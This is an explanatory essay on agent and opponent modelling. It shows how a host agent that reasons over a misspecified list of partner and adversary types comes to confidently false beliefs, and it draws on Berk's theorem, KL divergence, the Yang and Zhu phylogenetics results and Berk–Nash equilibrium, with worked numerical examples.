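# Wrong opponent models and lasting false beliefs about other agents

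## How does an agent form beliefs about an agent it has never met?

An agent that works with or against others needs some way of predicting what they will do. Researchers call this agent modelling, or opponent modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the term "opponent modelling" to early work on chess and similar games. In a common method, the agent starts with a fixed list of hypotheses about how the other agent might behave, and uses the other's actions to work out which hypothesis is most probable. The method is fast, and its predictions provably become correct eventually if the true behaviour is on the list. If the true behaviour is missing, the agent can become more and more certain of something false, such as that a willing partner is an adversary. Economists study the same failure as learning with misspecified models.

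For example, suppose an agent, the host, is working on a task, and a newcomer offers to share it. In every round, the newcomer either helps or holds back. If the host shares the task, it gains one point when the newcomer helps and loses one when the newcomer holds back. If the host works alone, its score does not change. We also assume, for now, that the host sees what the newcomer does in every round, even when the host works alone.

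The two have never trained together and share no conventions. Researchers call cooperation under these conditions ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to build an agent that collaborates efficiently and robustly with teammates it has not known before. Their example is a group of strangers in a foreign park who run to help an injured cyclist without knowing who among them has a phone or knows first aid. The strangers all want the same thing, but the host cannot assume a shared goal, since an adversary might also offer to share a task.

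### Types, and why a short list is fast

A host that starts without assumptions needs many observations to learn a newcomer's behaviour, because there are infinitely many possible rules for behaviour, and a rule may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes an alternative in which the host considers only a relatively small set of these rules, called types. The paper treats each type as a black-box program that takes in the history and returns the probability of each action. The program can work in any way internally, so a type can be a simple reflex, a learner that changes with experience, or an agent that itself reasons about the host.

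The host's hypothesised types are the types it considers possible, and the true type is the rule the newcomer actually follows. Hypothesised types can come from a domain expert, from data on earlier partners, or from a program that generates them from the task description. Stone and colleagues compared a capable ad hoc teammate to an agent with a toolbox, which contains one tool for each class of partner and a method for telling the classes apart.

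Suppose a host assumes that any newcomer is either a "partner", which helps in 90% of rounds, or an "adversary", which helps in 20%, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Each act of help is then 4.5 times as probable from a partner as from an adversary, and five in a row turn even odds into odds of about 1,845 to 1 in favour of a partner. A host with no such list could conclude much less from the same five rounds, because it could not rule out a newcomer that helps only 60% of the time, which would produce such a run about once in thirteen tries. The host with the list reaches its conclusion faster because it excluded such newcomers before the first round.

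### From observed actions to a decision

The usual general form of the method is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) introduced in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. It is named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who introduced the idea of types, and Richard Bellman, whose optimality equation governs the planning.

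The host begins with a prior P(θ), the probability it gives to each hypothesised type θ before it has seen anything. As the newcomer acts, the host computes how probable each type made the whole sequence of actions. This is the likelihood, a product with one factor per action:

L(H | θ) = π(a₁ | h₁, θ) × π(a₂ | h₂, θ) × … × π(aₜ | hₜ, θ)

H is the history up to the present, hₖ is the history just before the newcomer's k-th action aₖ, and π(aₖ | hₖ, θ) is the probability that type θ gave to that action at that point. Bayes' rule then yields the posterior:

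Pr(θ | H) = P(θ) L(H | θ) / Σ P(θ′) L(H | θ′)

where the sum runs over all hypothesised types θ′. Albrecht and colleagues call this the product posterior, because other ways of combining the evidence exist, such as adding the action probabilities where this formula multiplies them. With several strangers present, the host keeps one posterior for each and usually assumes that their types are independent.

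The denominator in Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the hypothesised types add up to one, even if all of them have predicted badly. The posterior therefore compares these types only with one another, so a type that predicts poorly can still end up with a probability near one if the others predict worse.

Suppose the newcomer helps twice and then holds back. The probability of this sequence is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for a partner and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for an adversary. With equal priors, the posterior for "partner" is 0.081 / 0.113, or about 72%. The host weights each type's probability of helping by that type's posterior, so the probability of help in the next round is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.70. Sharing the task is then worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 points on average, compared with zero for working alone, so the host shares.

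HBA proper looks further ahead than one round. For each of its own actions a, the agent computes

E(a) = Σ Pr(θ | H) × π(b | H, θ) × Q(a, b)

summing over the types θ and the newcomer's possible actions b. Q(a, b) is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the best continuation from wherever the two actions lead. The agent then takes the action with the highest E, choosing at random between equals. In effect it expands a tree of all possible futures. The cost grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states, so practical versions cut the tree off at some depth or sample from it.

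In the version that Albrecht and colleagues analyse, the agent also updates its posterior along every branch of the tree. It can therefore predict when an action would reveal something about the newcomer, and count that information as part of the action's value. They add that this reasoning assumes the true type is among those hypothesised. An agent whose list omits the true type will value an experiment by what it could reveal about types the newcomer does not have.

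### From Harsanyi's games to unfamiliar teammates

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) introduced types to game theory to analyse games whose players do not know one another's payoffs. For example, two firms may compete on price without knowing each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's payoffs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's payoffs to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this endless sequence of expectations with a random draw that assigns each player a type from a population of possible types. A type specifies a player's payoffs, resources and information. Every player learns its own type and knows the probabilities of the draw.

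That last assumption removes the regress and also guarantees that every player's true type is on every other player's list. Albrecht and colleagues note that the idea was controversial at the time because it required players to know the true distribution of types beforehand.

The AI researchers who adopted the method dropped the assumption that an agent knows which types the other players can have. Work on cooperation without prior coordination goes back at least to Bowling and McCracken in 2005, according to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a benchmark study of cooperation between language models. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy formalised the problem, they required that the agent not know the possible types. Instead, the user supplies a list of guesses.

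Current systems still work from a finite list of hypotheses about the other agent. *ReCollab* (2025) assumes that each teammate belongs to one of a finite set of types and uses a language model to identify which. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies, mainly in the cooking game Overcooked, an agent that plans with a language model and uses a product posterior to infer which skill from a finite library its partner is currently carrying out. Because partners change skills, the agent multiplies the probabilities of recent actions only. It doesn't have access to the partner's real rule for choosing moves, so it scores each move by how probable it would have been if the agent itself had been carrying out that skill. This shortcut is practical, but it means that no hypothesis on the list describes a partner that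 performs a familiar skill in an unfamiliar way.

### What holds when the true type is on the list

The main positive result comes from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). In its model, players repeat a game forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, each player's predictions of future play eventually become accurate. If the players also maximise their expected payoffs, play must eventually follow a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

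"Compatible" here refers to absolute continuity, which means that every event with a positive true probability must also have a positive probability under the player's belief. The host may think the actual course of events very unlikely, but it must not have ruled it out. A list that contains the true type meets this condition automatically. If the host gives the true type a prior of 5%, it assigns every event at least 5% of that event's true probability, so it can assign zero only to events whose true probability is zero.

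Absolute continuity is stricter than it looks because it also covers events that take infinitely many rounds to unfold. For example, a newcomer might help at random in half of all rounds. The host, which considers only two types of newcomer, those that help 90% of the time and those that help 20%, gives positive probability to every finite sequence of actions this newcomer could produce. But it is certain that the long-run share of help will be either 90% or 20%. Absolute continuity fails because the host gives the true share, 50%, probability zero.

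Predictions can still be good when the condition fails. A host that spread its prior smoothly over all helping rates between 0 and 100% would give probability zero to any exact rate, including the true one. It would still learn to predict this newcomer well, because its belief could narrow in on the true rate from both sides. A host that considers only two widely separated types can't do this, because neither type is near the true rate.

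Albrecht and colleagues extended the Kalai–Lehrer result to HBA in settings where the environment changes state as the agents act, by treating the environment as another player whose moves are the changes of state. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the newcomer keeps one type throughout, that this type is among the hypothesised ones, and that every hypothesised type starts with a positive prior. Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which the true probability of every possible continuation lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the probability that the host assigns to it. The newcomer need not be rational or hold beliefs of its own.

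This guarantee covers predictions of future play, but an agent can predict play correctly without knowing the other player's type. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a player that answers C with C, but responds to a D by switching to D permanently with probability λ. The agent considers two possible types, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.5. If it always plays C, it predicts perfectly but learns nothing about λ. If it plays D once and the other player switches immediately, even odds become five to one in favour of λ = 0.5. The odds then stay there, because both types predict D in every later round. Types that an agent cannot tell apart from the evidence may still differ in how they would have responded to other actions, and an agent deciding whether to change course needs to know those responses.

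The requirement that the other player keep a single type also matters. In another of their examples, the other player draws a new type at random each round, either one that always plays A or one that always plays B. Once both actions have occurred, the observed history has probability zero under each type, so the posterior is undefined (zero divided by zero). The list of possible types included both simple types but not the complete rule the player followed, which was to choose A or B at random each round.

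An agent's list of possible types may not include the other agent's true type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, acknowledge that assuming the true type is included yields a weaker form of the coordination problem than the one HBA was meant for. Game theory gives another reason to doubt this assumption. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, players who optimise against beliefs that satisfy a certain diversity condition will each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a related impossibility result for a large class of such games. So when both agents learn and optimise, the true type can be missing for systematic reasons, and even a more careful designer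 might not have thought of it.

### Misspecification

The host's set of hypothesised types is misspecified when it does not contain the newcomer's true type. HBA runs the same way whether or not the set is misspecified. *E-HBA* (2019), which builds on HBA, points out that the agent does not know in advance whether the other player follows one of the hypothesised types.

Evidence can correct a bad prior, but not a missing type. If the host initially gives "partner" a probability of only 1% and the newcomer is in fact a partner, an average round multiplies the odds in favour of "partner" by about three, so they reach even after about four rounds. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019), Albrecht and colleagues keep the true type on the list throughout, which separates the effect of the prior from that of a missing type. They report that priors can still have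 a significant effect on long-term payoffs. The size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Giving a type a prior of exactly zero amounts to removing it from the list, because no evidence can raise it.

Noise doesn't make the host's model misspecified either, provided that the types allow for it. The partner type holds back in one round out of ten, so the host expects those lapses. If the host had written the type as "always helps", a single lapse would have permanently reduced that type's likelihood to zero. The model would then have been misspecified, because the newcomer's rule would have included occasional lapses and no rule on the list would have allowed for them.

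With too little data, the host remains unsure, as it was at 72% after three rounds. More rounds will settle the matter if the other agent's true type is on the host's list, but they will not add a missing type. More rounds will also overcome noise that the host has allowed for, and a poor prior, as long as that prior gives the true type a nonzero probability.

Now suppose the newcomer is willing to help but does so in only half of all rounds, and spends the other half checking its own work to avoid spoiling the host's. The host has no type for this behavior. It has only "partner", which helps in 90% of rounds, and "adversary", which helps in 20%, and after every round its update rule divides all its belief between the two. What will the host believe after a thousand rounds?

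## What does it come to believe when the true type is missing?

After a thousand rounds, the host is all but certain that this newcomer is an adversary, even though the newcomer was willing to help all along. Suppose the newcomer helped in exactly 500 of those rounds. Each act of help multiplied the odds for "partner" by 4.5, but each round of holding back multiplied the odds for "adversary" by 0.8/0.1 = 8. Together they leave the odds at (8/4.5)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁵ to 1, for "adversary".

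The host still sees every action, and the newcomer helps at the same rate whatever the host does, so the host's decisions cannot change the evidence. The rounds are like tosses of a biased coin. Statisticians have known since the 1960s what Bayes' rule does with such evidence when every hypothesis is wrong.

### The posterior settles on the best-fit type

The outcome depends on how badly each type predicts the newcomer, and the measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let q(b) be the true probability of action b in any round, and π(b | θ) the probability that type θ gives to it. Then

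D(θ) = Σ q(b) ln [ q(b) / π(b | θ) ]

where the sum runs over the possible actions and ln is the natural logarithm. D(θ) is the log-likelihood that type θ loses per round, on average, against the true rule. It is zero if the type gives every action its true probability and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the type rules out something the newcomer sometimes does.

With only two actions, a true help rate q and a hypothesised help rate p, the formula becomes

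D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For the newcomer that helps half the time, the divergence is 0.511 for "partner" (p = 0.9) and 0.223 for "adversary" (p = 0.2). The adversary is the best-fit type because its divergence is smallest. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence changes when truth and hypothesis are exchanged. If the newcomer helped 90% of the time and the hypothesis were 50%, the divergence would be 0.368 instead of 0.511.

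Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence, even if none of them is true. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a version of the theorem in which the posterior probability of all hypotheses that fit worse than these by at least some fixed margin falls exponentially with the number of observations.

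For a short list of types, the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. Let θ* be the best-fit type and θ any other. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

ln [ Pr(θ* | H) / Pr(θ | H) ] = ln [ P(θ*) / P(θ) ] + Σ ln [ π(aₖ | θ*) / π(aₖ | θ) ]

The first term on the right comes from the prior and never changes. The sum gains one term per round. These terms are independent draws from the same distribution because the newcomer acts the same way every round, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches the expected value, D(θ) − D(θ*). After n rounds the sum is close to n times this gap, and the odds against θ grow roughly as exp(n[D(θ) − D(θ*)]). In the example the gap is 0.288, so the odds for "adversary" grow by a factor of about 1.33 per round.

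The true rule q affects the comparison between the two types only by generating the data. If the true type were on the list, its divergence would be zero, and the same argument would show that the host finds it. When the true type is missing, the argument shows that the host settles on the listed type with the smallest divergence.

For an infinite list, the result also requires that the averages converge for all hypotheses together and that the prior put some probability near the best fit. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite number of parameters can describe. Types can also react to the history, which makes successive actions dependent, and Esponda and Pouzo credit a 2009 paper by Shalizi with covering dependent data. They also point out that non-Bayesian methods can have the same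 problem. White showed in 1982 that maximum likelihood, which picks the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, converges to the same best fit.

### A newcomer that resembles a partner

A newcomer that helps half the time is at least nearer to the adversary's 20% than to the partner's 90%. Nearness, however, is not what the theorem measures. Suppose the host instead expects a partner to help in 95% of rounds and an adversary in 40%, and the newcomer helps in 70%. Sharing the task with this newcomer would earn the host 0.40 points per round on average. Its help rate is 25 percentage points from the partner's and 30 from the adversary's. The divergences are

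partner: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = −0.214 + 0.538 = 0.324

adversary: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.40) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.60) = 0.392 − 0.208 = 0.184

The adversary fits better by 0.140 per round. If the host starts from even odds, the expected log odds after 50 rounds are 7.0, or about 1,100 to 1 in favor of "adversary". The host then predicts help in 40% of rounds and values sharing at 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 points, so it works alone and forgoes 0.40 points in every round.

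Starting with more trust only delays this. If the host began with odds of a million to one in favour of "partner", the expected evidence would cancel those odds after about 99 rounds.

The rounds in which the newcomer holds back cause this. A partner would hold back in only 5% of rounds and an adversary in 60%, so each such round multiplies the odds for "adversary" by 12. An act of help multiplies the odds for "partner" by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, because adversaries also help in 40% of rounds. On a logarithmic scale, it takes 2.87 acts of help to offset one round of holding back, but this newcomer helps only 2.33 times for each round in which it holds back.

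The same comparison gives the dividing line. The two hypotheses fit equally well at the help rate q where the evidence for each cancels on average:

q ln(0.95/0.40) = (1 − q) ln(0.60/0.05)

0.865 q = 2.485 (1 − q)

q = 2.485 / 3.350 ≈ 0.742

In the long run, the host classes a newcomer as an adversary if it helps less than about 74.2% of the time, and as a partner if it helps more. The midpoint between the two hypothesised rates is 67.5%, so newcomers that help between 67.5% and 74.2% of the time are classed as adversaries even though their rates are closer to the partner's. The evidence supports the opposite verdict just as strongly for a slightly more helpful newcomer. At a help rate of 80%, the expected evidence after 50 rounds favours "partner" by about 17,000 to 1.

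The line also rises with how often the designer assumes partners help, so an idealised description of partners makes the host less likely to class a fairly good cooperator as one. If the host believed that partners help in 99% of rounds, the line would rise to about 82%, because each failure to help would be 60-to-1 evidence against the newcomer being a partner. If it believed that partners help in 85% of rounds, the line would drop to about 65%, and the host would class the same 70% newcomer as a partner.

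This is a general property of Bayesian updating. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the statistical literature, traces it to the logarithm in the penalty for each observation. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the hypothesis gave to the observation, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Conclusions can therefore change a great deal when an analyst removes one outlying observation or slightly alters the probabilities a model gives to rare events. Those probabilities are also the hardest for a designer to check, because rare events supply little data.

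### A ranking, with no measure of truth

At odds of 1,100 to 1, the host gives "adversary" a probability of 99.9%, yet that hypothesis predicts the newcomer's behavior very badly. An adversary of the kind on the host's list would help in about 20 rounds out of 50, and would help in 35 or more only about once in 60,000 tries. A partner would help in 35 or fewer only about once in 80 million tries. Someone who looked at either figure alone would reject the type it describes. The posterior doesn't show that both types fit badly, because it only ranks them against each other.

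Jewson describes a justification for the posterior, due to Bissiri and colleagues, that does not require any hypothesis to be true. It treats the posterior as the belief that best balances staying close to the prior with giving weight to hypotheses that have a small logarithmic loss on the data. This makes the posterior sensible for anyone who accepts that loss as the right measure of a bad prediction, but it is doubtful that the host should. The host cares about points, which depend on whether help is more likely than not. The adversary hypothesis gets this wrong and the partner hypothesis gets it right, yet the adversary hypothesis has the smaller logarithmic loss.

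The host's predictions also become worse as it learns. With even odds and no evidence, it would predict help with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675, close to the true 0.70. After 50 typical rounds it predicts about 0.40. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, calculated the same effect for a learner that sees tosses of a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, a 30% or a 60% chance of heads. Averaged over all possible sequences of tosses, the learner's estimate is close to 50% after a few tosses and then moves towards 60%. They found a similar decline with a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves, when the true curve contained an abrupt step, so the problem can also occur with a large and flexible set of hypotheses.

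A long record of 70% help is strong evidence about whether "partner" or "adversary" describes the newcomer better, but the host cannot treat it as support for a mixture of the two. Weights of 6/11 on "partner" and 5/11 on "adversary" would predict help with probability exactly 0.70. To the host, though, those weights mean a 55% chance that the newcomer helps at a rate of 95% in every round and a 45% chance that it helps at 40% in every round.

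Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, stress that with a finite list of hypotheses, a Bayesian's predictions converge to those of the closest single hypothesis, even if some mixture of the hypotheses matches the truth perfectly. In one of their examples, a person studies how diet and sleep affect health, and every hypothesis the person considers wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent. A suitable mixture of these hypotheses would reproduce the real correlation, but Bayesian updating drives the person away from that mixture.

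### Ties and endless swings

If two types fit equally well, the gap in the exponent is zero and the theorem no longer determines which one the host comes to believe. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles, even on a fixed split between the two. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 25% or 75% of the time.

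Each head multiplies the odds for "75%" by three, and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, the odds after any number of tosses are 3 raised to the power of heads minus tails. That difference is a random walk with steps of +1 and −1 and no tendency in either direction. A lead of five heads gives odds of 243 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, either heads or tails typically leads by around 100, and there is only about a 4% chance that the learner gives both hypotheses more than 1% probability.

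The walk returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes any bound in both directions. The learner therefore alternates forever between being nearly certain of "75%" and nearly certain of "25%". A different prior does not prevent this, because it only moves the starting point. The swings are irregular, and the average wait between returns to zero is infinite, so the learner can stay nearly certain of one false value for a very long time before reversing.

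In the host's case, an exact tie requires a newcomer that helps at the dividing rate of about 74.2%. That will almost never happen, but near-ties behave like ties for a long time. If the newcomer helps 73% of the time, the log odds shift towards "adversary" by an average of only 0.04 per round, while random variation moves them by about 1.5 in a typical round. The total drift takes about 1,400 rounds to match the typical size of the accumulated variation. Even then, about one host in six still favours "partner", usually with great confidence.

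### Overconfidence in the comparison of wrong models

Biologists encountered this behaviour when studying evolutionary trees, which describe how species descend from common ancestors. Bayesian methods compute a probability for each possible tree from DNA sequences, and these probabilities tend to be close to 0% or 100%. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, gave a biologically reasonable tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 positions in the DNA. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, report that researchers commonly print the probability of a grouping only if it is below 100%, since most estimates are 100%. Some of these groupings must be wrong, because different analyses of the same species produce different trees with equally extreme probabilities.

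Yang and Zhu traced the problem to comparing models that are all wrong. They began with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, both hypotheses have probabilities between 1% and 99% in only 27% of datasets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. In the rest, one hypothesis has a probability above 99%, although the data contain no information in favour of either.

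They then improved one hypothesis slightly, from 40% to 42%. Berk's theorem now guarantees that the probability eventually concentrates on 42%. With 1,000 tosses, however, the worse hypothesis still receives more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of datasets, and this rate stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. In their words, the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." This happens only when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If both are too low, such as 40% and 42%, the better one dominates without this period of overconfidence in the worse one.

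For the trees themselves, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA sequences for four species from a known tree. In the simulation some positions in the DNA evolved faster than others, while the analysis assumed that all evolved at the same rate. Every candidate tree was therefore part of a wrong model, but the true tree was the least wrong. They produced 1,000 datasets at each of several lengths and counted how often a false tree received more than 99%:

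| Positions in the DNA | Datasets in which a false tree received over 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

Over the first tenfold increase in data, strongly supported errors became four times as common. The simulation's true tree had one very short internal branch, which makes the candidates hard to tell apart, so these error rates do not apply to all real trees. As the theory predicts for near-ties, confidence grows with the amount of data before the better model gains a reliable lead.

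It is debatable whether this is a fault of Bayes' rule. Yang and Zhu argue that an inference method should not be extremely sensitive to the assumed model. To the objection that the rule worked correctly and the user erred by leaving out the true model, they reply that decades of work on models of DNA evolution have not removed the problem. Their reply is stronger for an agent meeting strangers, because Nachbar's results give reasons to expect that even a careful designer's list will be missing types.

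The effect also appears outside biology. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine variants of a macroeconomic model, in which one variant had received a probability of 99%. They drew 1,000 new datasets by resampling blocks of the original data. Only 35% of these gave any variant more than 99%, and the winners were spread over five variants. They also re-examined a study of how the brain processes speech, which had given a probability of 100% to one region as the place where the sound signal enters a three-region network. When they resampled the subjects, the analysis sometimes gave conclusive support to another region.

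Oelrich and colleagues also derived the conditions under which this happens in linear regression, a standard method for predicting one quantity from others. The evidence varies most from sample to sample when the competing models approximate the truth in very different ways, when they have many parameters they don't share, and when they understate the variability of the data. A few widely separated models are therefore especially likely to produce false certainty. The size of each model's error matters only indirectly, because models that are further from the truth can also be further from each other.

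The host's list of one very helpful type and one rather unhelpful type fits that description, although its types are not regressions. With the newcomer that helps 70% of the time, the log odds for "adversary" after 50 rounds average 7.0, with a standard deviation of about 10.9 across runs. At that point the host is more than 99% sure it has met an adversary in 55% of runs, and more than 99% sure it has met a partner in another 14%. By 1,000 rounds almost all runs agree, and only about one host in 500 still favours "partner".

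## What happens when its actions shape the evidence?

So far, the newcomer has helped at the same rate whatever the host did. Now suppose it helps in 80% of rounds when the host shares the task and in 60% when the host works alone. The host still sees what the newcomer does in every round. The host also still considers only two types, a partner that helps 95% of the time and an adversary that helps 40% of the time. Neither type reacts to the host's choices.

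The host's actions now determine which type fits better. The partner type fits better if the observed help rate is above about 74.2%, and the adversary type fits better if it is below. If the host always shares, it sees a rate of 80% and becomes sure that it has met a partner. It then expects sharing to earn 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points per round, so it keeps sharing. If the host always works alone, it sees a rate of 60% and becomes sure that it has met an adversary. It then expects sharing to earn −0.20 points per round, so it keeps working alone, although sharing would earn 0.60.

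We can't use Berk's theorem to determine which of these beliefs the host will end up with, because the theorem takes the source of the data as given. Here the host's belief determines its action, the action determines the data, and the data determine which belief fits best. To find where this loop can settle, we look for a belief that leads to a pattern of behaviour whose data make that same belief fit best.

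### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2016) gave a general definition of such a resting point in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*. In their 2026 chapter, they trace the idea behind it to the economist Frank Hahn, who argued in 1973 that equilibrium requires that new data no longer lead agents to revise their theories. Other economists soon studied firms with mistaken theories of their markets but did not connect this work to Berk's theorem.

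The definition is simplest for a single agent. In every period, the agent takes an action a, observes an outcome y and receives a payoff that depends on both. Let q(y | a) be the true probability of the outcome and π(y | a, θ) the probability that hypothesis θ gives to it. The KL divergence then has a separate value for each action:

D(θ, a) = Σ q(y | a) ln [ q(y | a) / π(y | a, θ) ]

where the sum runs over outcomes. If σ(a) is the long-run share of periods in which the agent takes action a, hypothesis θ loses on average

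D(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) D(θ, a)

per period, where the sum runs over actions. The pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ, which gives probability μ(θ) to each hypothesis, that meets two conditions:

1. Optimality: every action with σ(a) > 0 maximises Σ μ(θ) U(a, θ), where U(a, θ) is the expected payoff of the action if θ is true.
2. Belief restriction: every hypothesis with μ(θ) > 0 minimises D(θ, σ).

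Both of the host's resting points meet these conditions. If the host always works alone, the divergence is 0.556 for "partner" and 0.081 for "adversary", so it must believe the other agent is an adversary, and working alone is then its best choice. If it always shares, the divergences are 0.140 and 0.335, so it must believe the other agent is a partner, and sharing is best. In a third equilibrium, the host shares in about 71% of rounds. The overall help rate is then 74.2%, the two types fit equally well, and the host is indifferent between sharing and working alone if it gives "partner" a probability of 18%.

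In a game, several players learn at once, and what one player observes depends on what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo therefore separate the objective game, which is the true situation, from each player's subjective model, which is the set of hypotheses that the player considers possible. Leaving aside private information, player i's average loss is

Dᵢ(θ, σ) = Σ σᵢ(a) Σ q(y | a, σ) ln [ q(y | a, σ) / πᵢ(y | a, θ) ]

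Here σ describes the behaviour of all players, σᵢ is player i's part of it, and q(y | a, σ) is the true probability that player i gets outcome y when it takes action a and the others behave as σ describes. A Berk–Nash equilibrium of the game is a σ for which every player has a belief that meets both conditions. Because q depends on σ, a change in one player's behaviour can change which of another player's hypotheses fits best.

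Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one such equilibrium, provided that the sets of hypotheses meet certain conditions. One condition concerns hypotheses that give a possible event zero probability. For example, suppose that action A succeeds 25% of the time and action B 75% of the time, and that the agent considers only two hypotheses. The first is that A never succeeds and B succeeds 75% of the time, and the second is that both succeed 25% of the time. The payoffs make A the best action under the first hypothesis and B the best under the second. If the agent takes A with any regularity, A's successes rule out the first hypothesis, leaving the second, under which B is best. If the agent takes only B, the first hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly, but A is best under that hypothesis, so no pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium.

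### Why behaviour can settle only at an equilibrium

The definition does not mention Bayes' rule, but there is a close connection. If a Bayesian agent chooses what looks best in each period and its actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a single agent, Esponda and Pouzo prove this roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the actions converge to a*. Over time, almost all of the agent's data then come from a* or from actions very close to it.
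2. These data are not independent draws from one distribution, because each action depends on earlier outcomes. But once the agent has acted, the outcome is a fresh draw from the true distribution for that action. The averaging behind Berk's theorem therefore still works, and the posterior probability of hypotheses that fit worse under a* shrinks to zero.
3. The posterior itself may continue to move, for example between two hypotheses that fit equally well. Even so, there is always a sequence of dates along which it approaches some belief μ*, and μ* gives positive probability only to best-fitting hypotheses.
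4. At each of those dates, the agent's action was optimal for its belief. Expected payoffs change continuously with actions and beliefs, so a* is optimal under μ*. Both conditions for an equilibrium therefore hold.

This result lets an analyst rule out end points without following the agent's beliefs round by round. For example, one newcomer helped 70% of the time whatever the host did. The host could not have settled on sharing with that newcomer, because the best-fit type was the adversary.

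Under the theorem, any limit of the agent's actions must be an equilibrium, but the actions may never converge, as Esponda and Pouzo (2021) state explicitly in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*. In a well-known example, a monopolist with a wrong model of demand switches between two prices forever. The theorem also does not guarantee that an agent can reach every equilibrium. The 2016 paper gives only a partial converse, for players who start from suitably chosen beliefs and make small mistakes that vanish over time. Learning does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium either.

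Two assumptions of the basic theorem matter for an agent such as HBA, which plans ahead in a changing environment. The first is that the agent considers only the current period's payoff. An agent that plans ahead might keep experimenting because it expects to learn from it. The theorem still holds for such an agent if all best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions about the actions it takes in the long run, since it then expects to learn nothing more from those actions.

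The other assumption is that every period presents the same problem. The 2021 paper allows actions to change a lasting state, such as the agent's savings. A newcomer that responds to how the host treated it in the previous round would also require this version, with the previous round as part of the state. In this setting, the theorem needs one of three extra conditions: the agent believes that the current state has no effect on the next, only one prediction fits the data best whatever the agent does, or every state keeps occurring.

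### An overconfident agent

The best-studied case of the loop is overconfidence. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) asked what people who overrate their own ability learn about everything else that affects their results.

Suppose an agent's output is

y = (ability + a) × θ + noise

where a is its effort, θ is the return to effort, and the noise has a standard normal distribution. Effort costs the agent a²/2. Its true ability is 1 and the true return is 4, but it is certain that its ability is 4 and tries to learn the return from its output. (The overconfidence is large so that the effect is easy to see.) An agent that knew the truth would maximise 4(1 + a) − a²/2. It would choose an effort of 4 and earn 20 − 8 = 12 points on average.

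The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance one is half the squared difference between their means. In this case,

D(θ, a) = ½ [ (4 + a)θ − 4(1 + a) ]²

This is zero, its lowest possible value, when

θ = 4(1 + a) / (4 + a)

which is less than 4 at every level of effort. The agent expects more output than it gets, and since it will not lower its estimate of its own ability, it must lower its estimate of the return.

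Given a belief θ, the agent maximises (4 + a)θ − a²/2, so it chooses a = θ. In equilibrium, its effort must equal the best-fitting return that this effort produces:

a = 4(1 + a) / (4 + a)

a² + 4a = 4 + 4a

a = 2

The agent ends up believing that the return is half its true value, and it works half as hard as it should. Its average payoff is 12 − 2 = 10 points.

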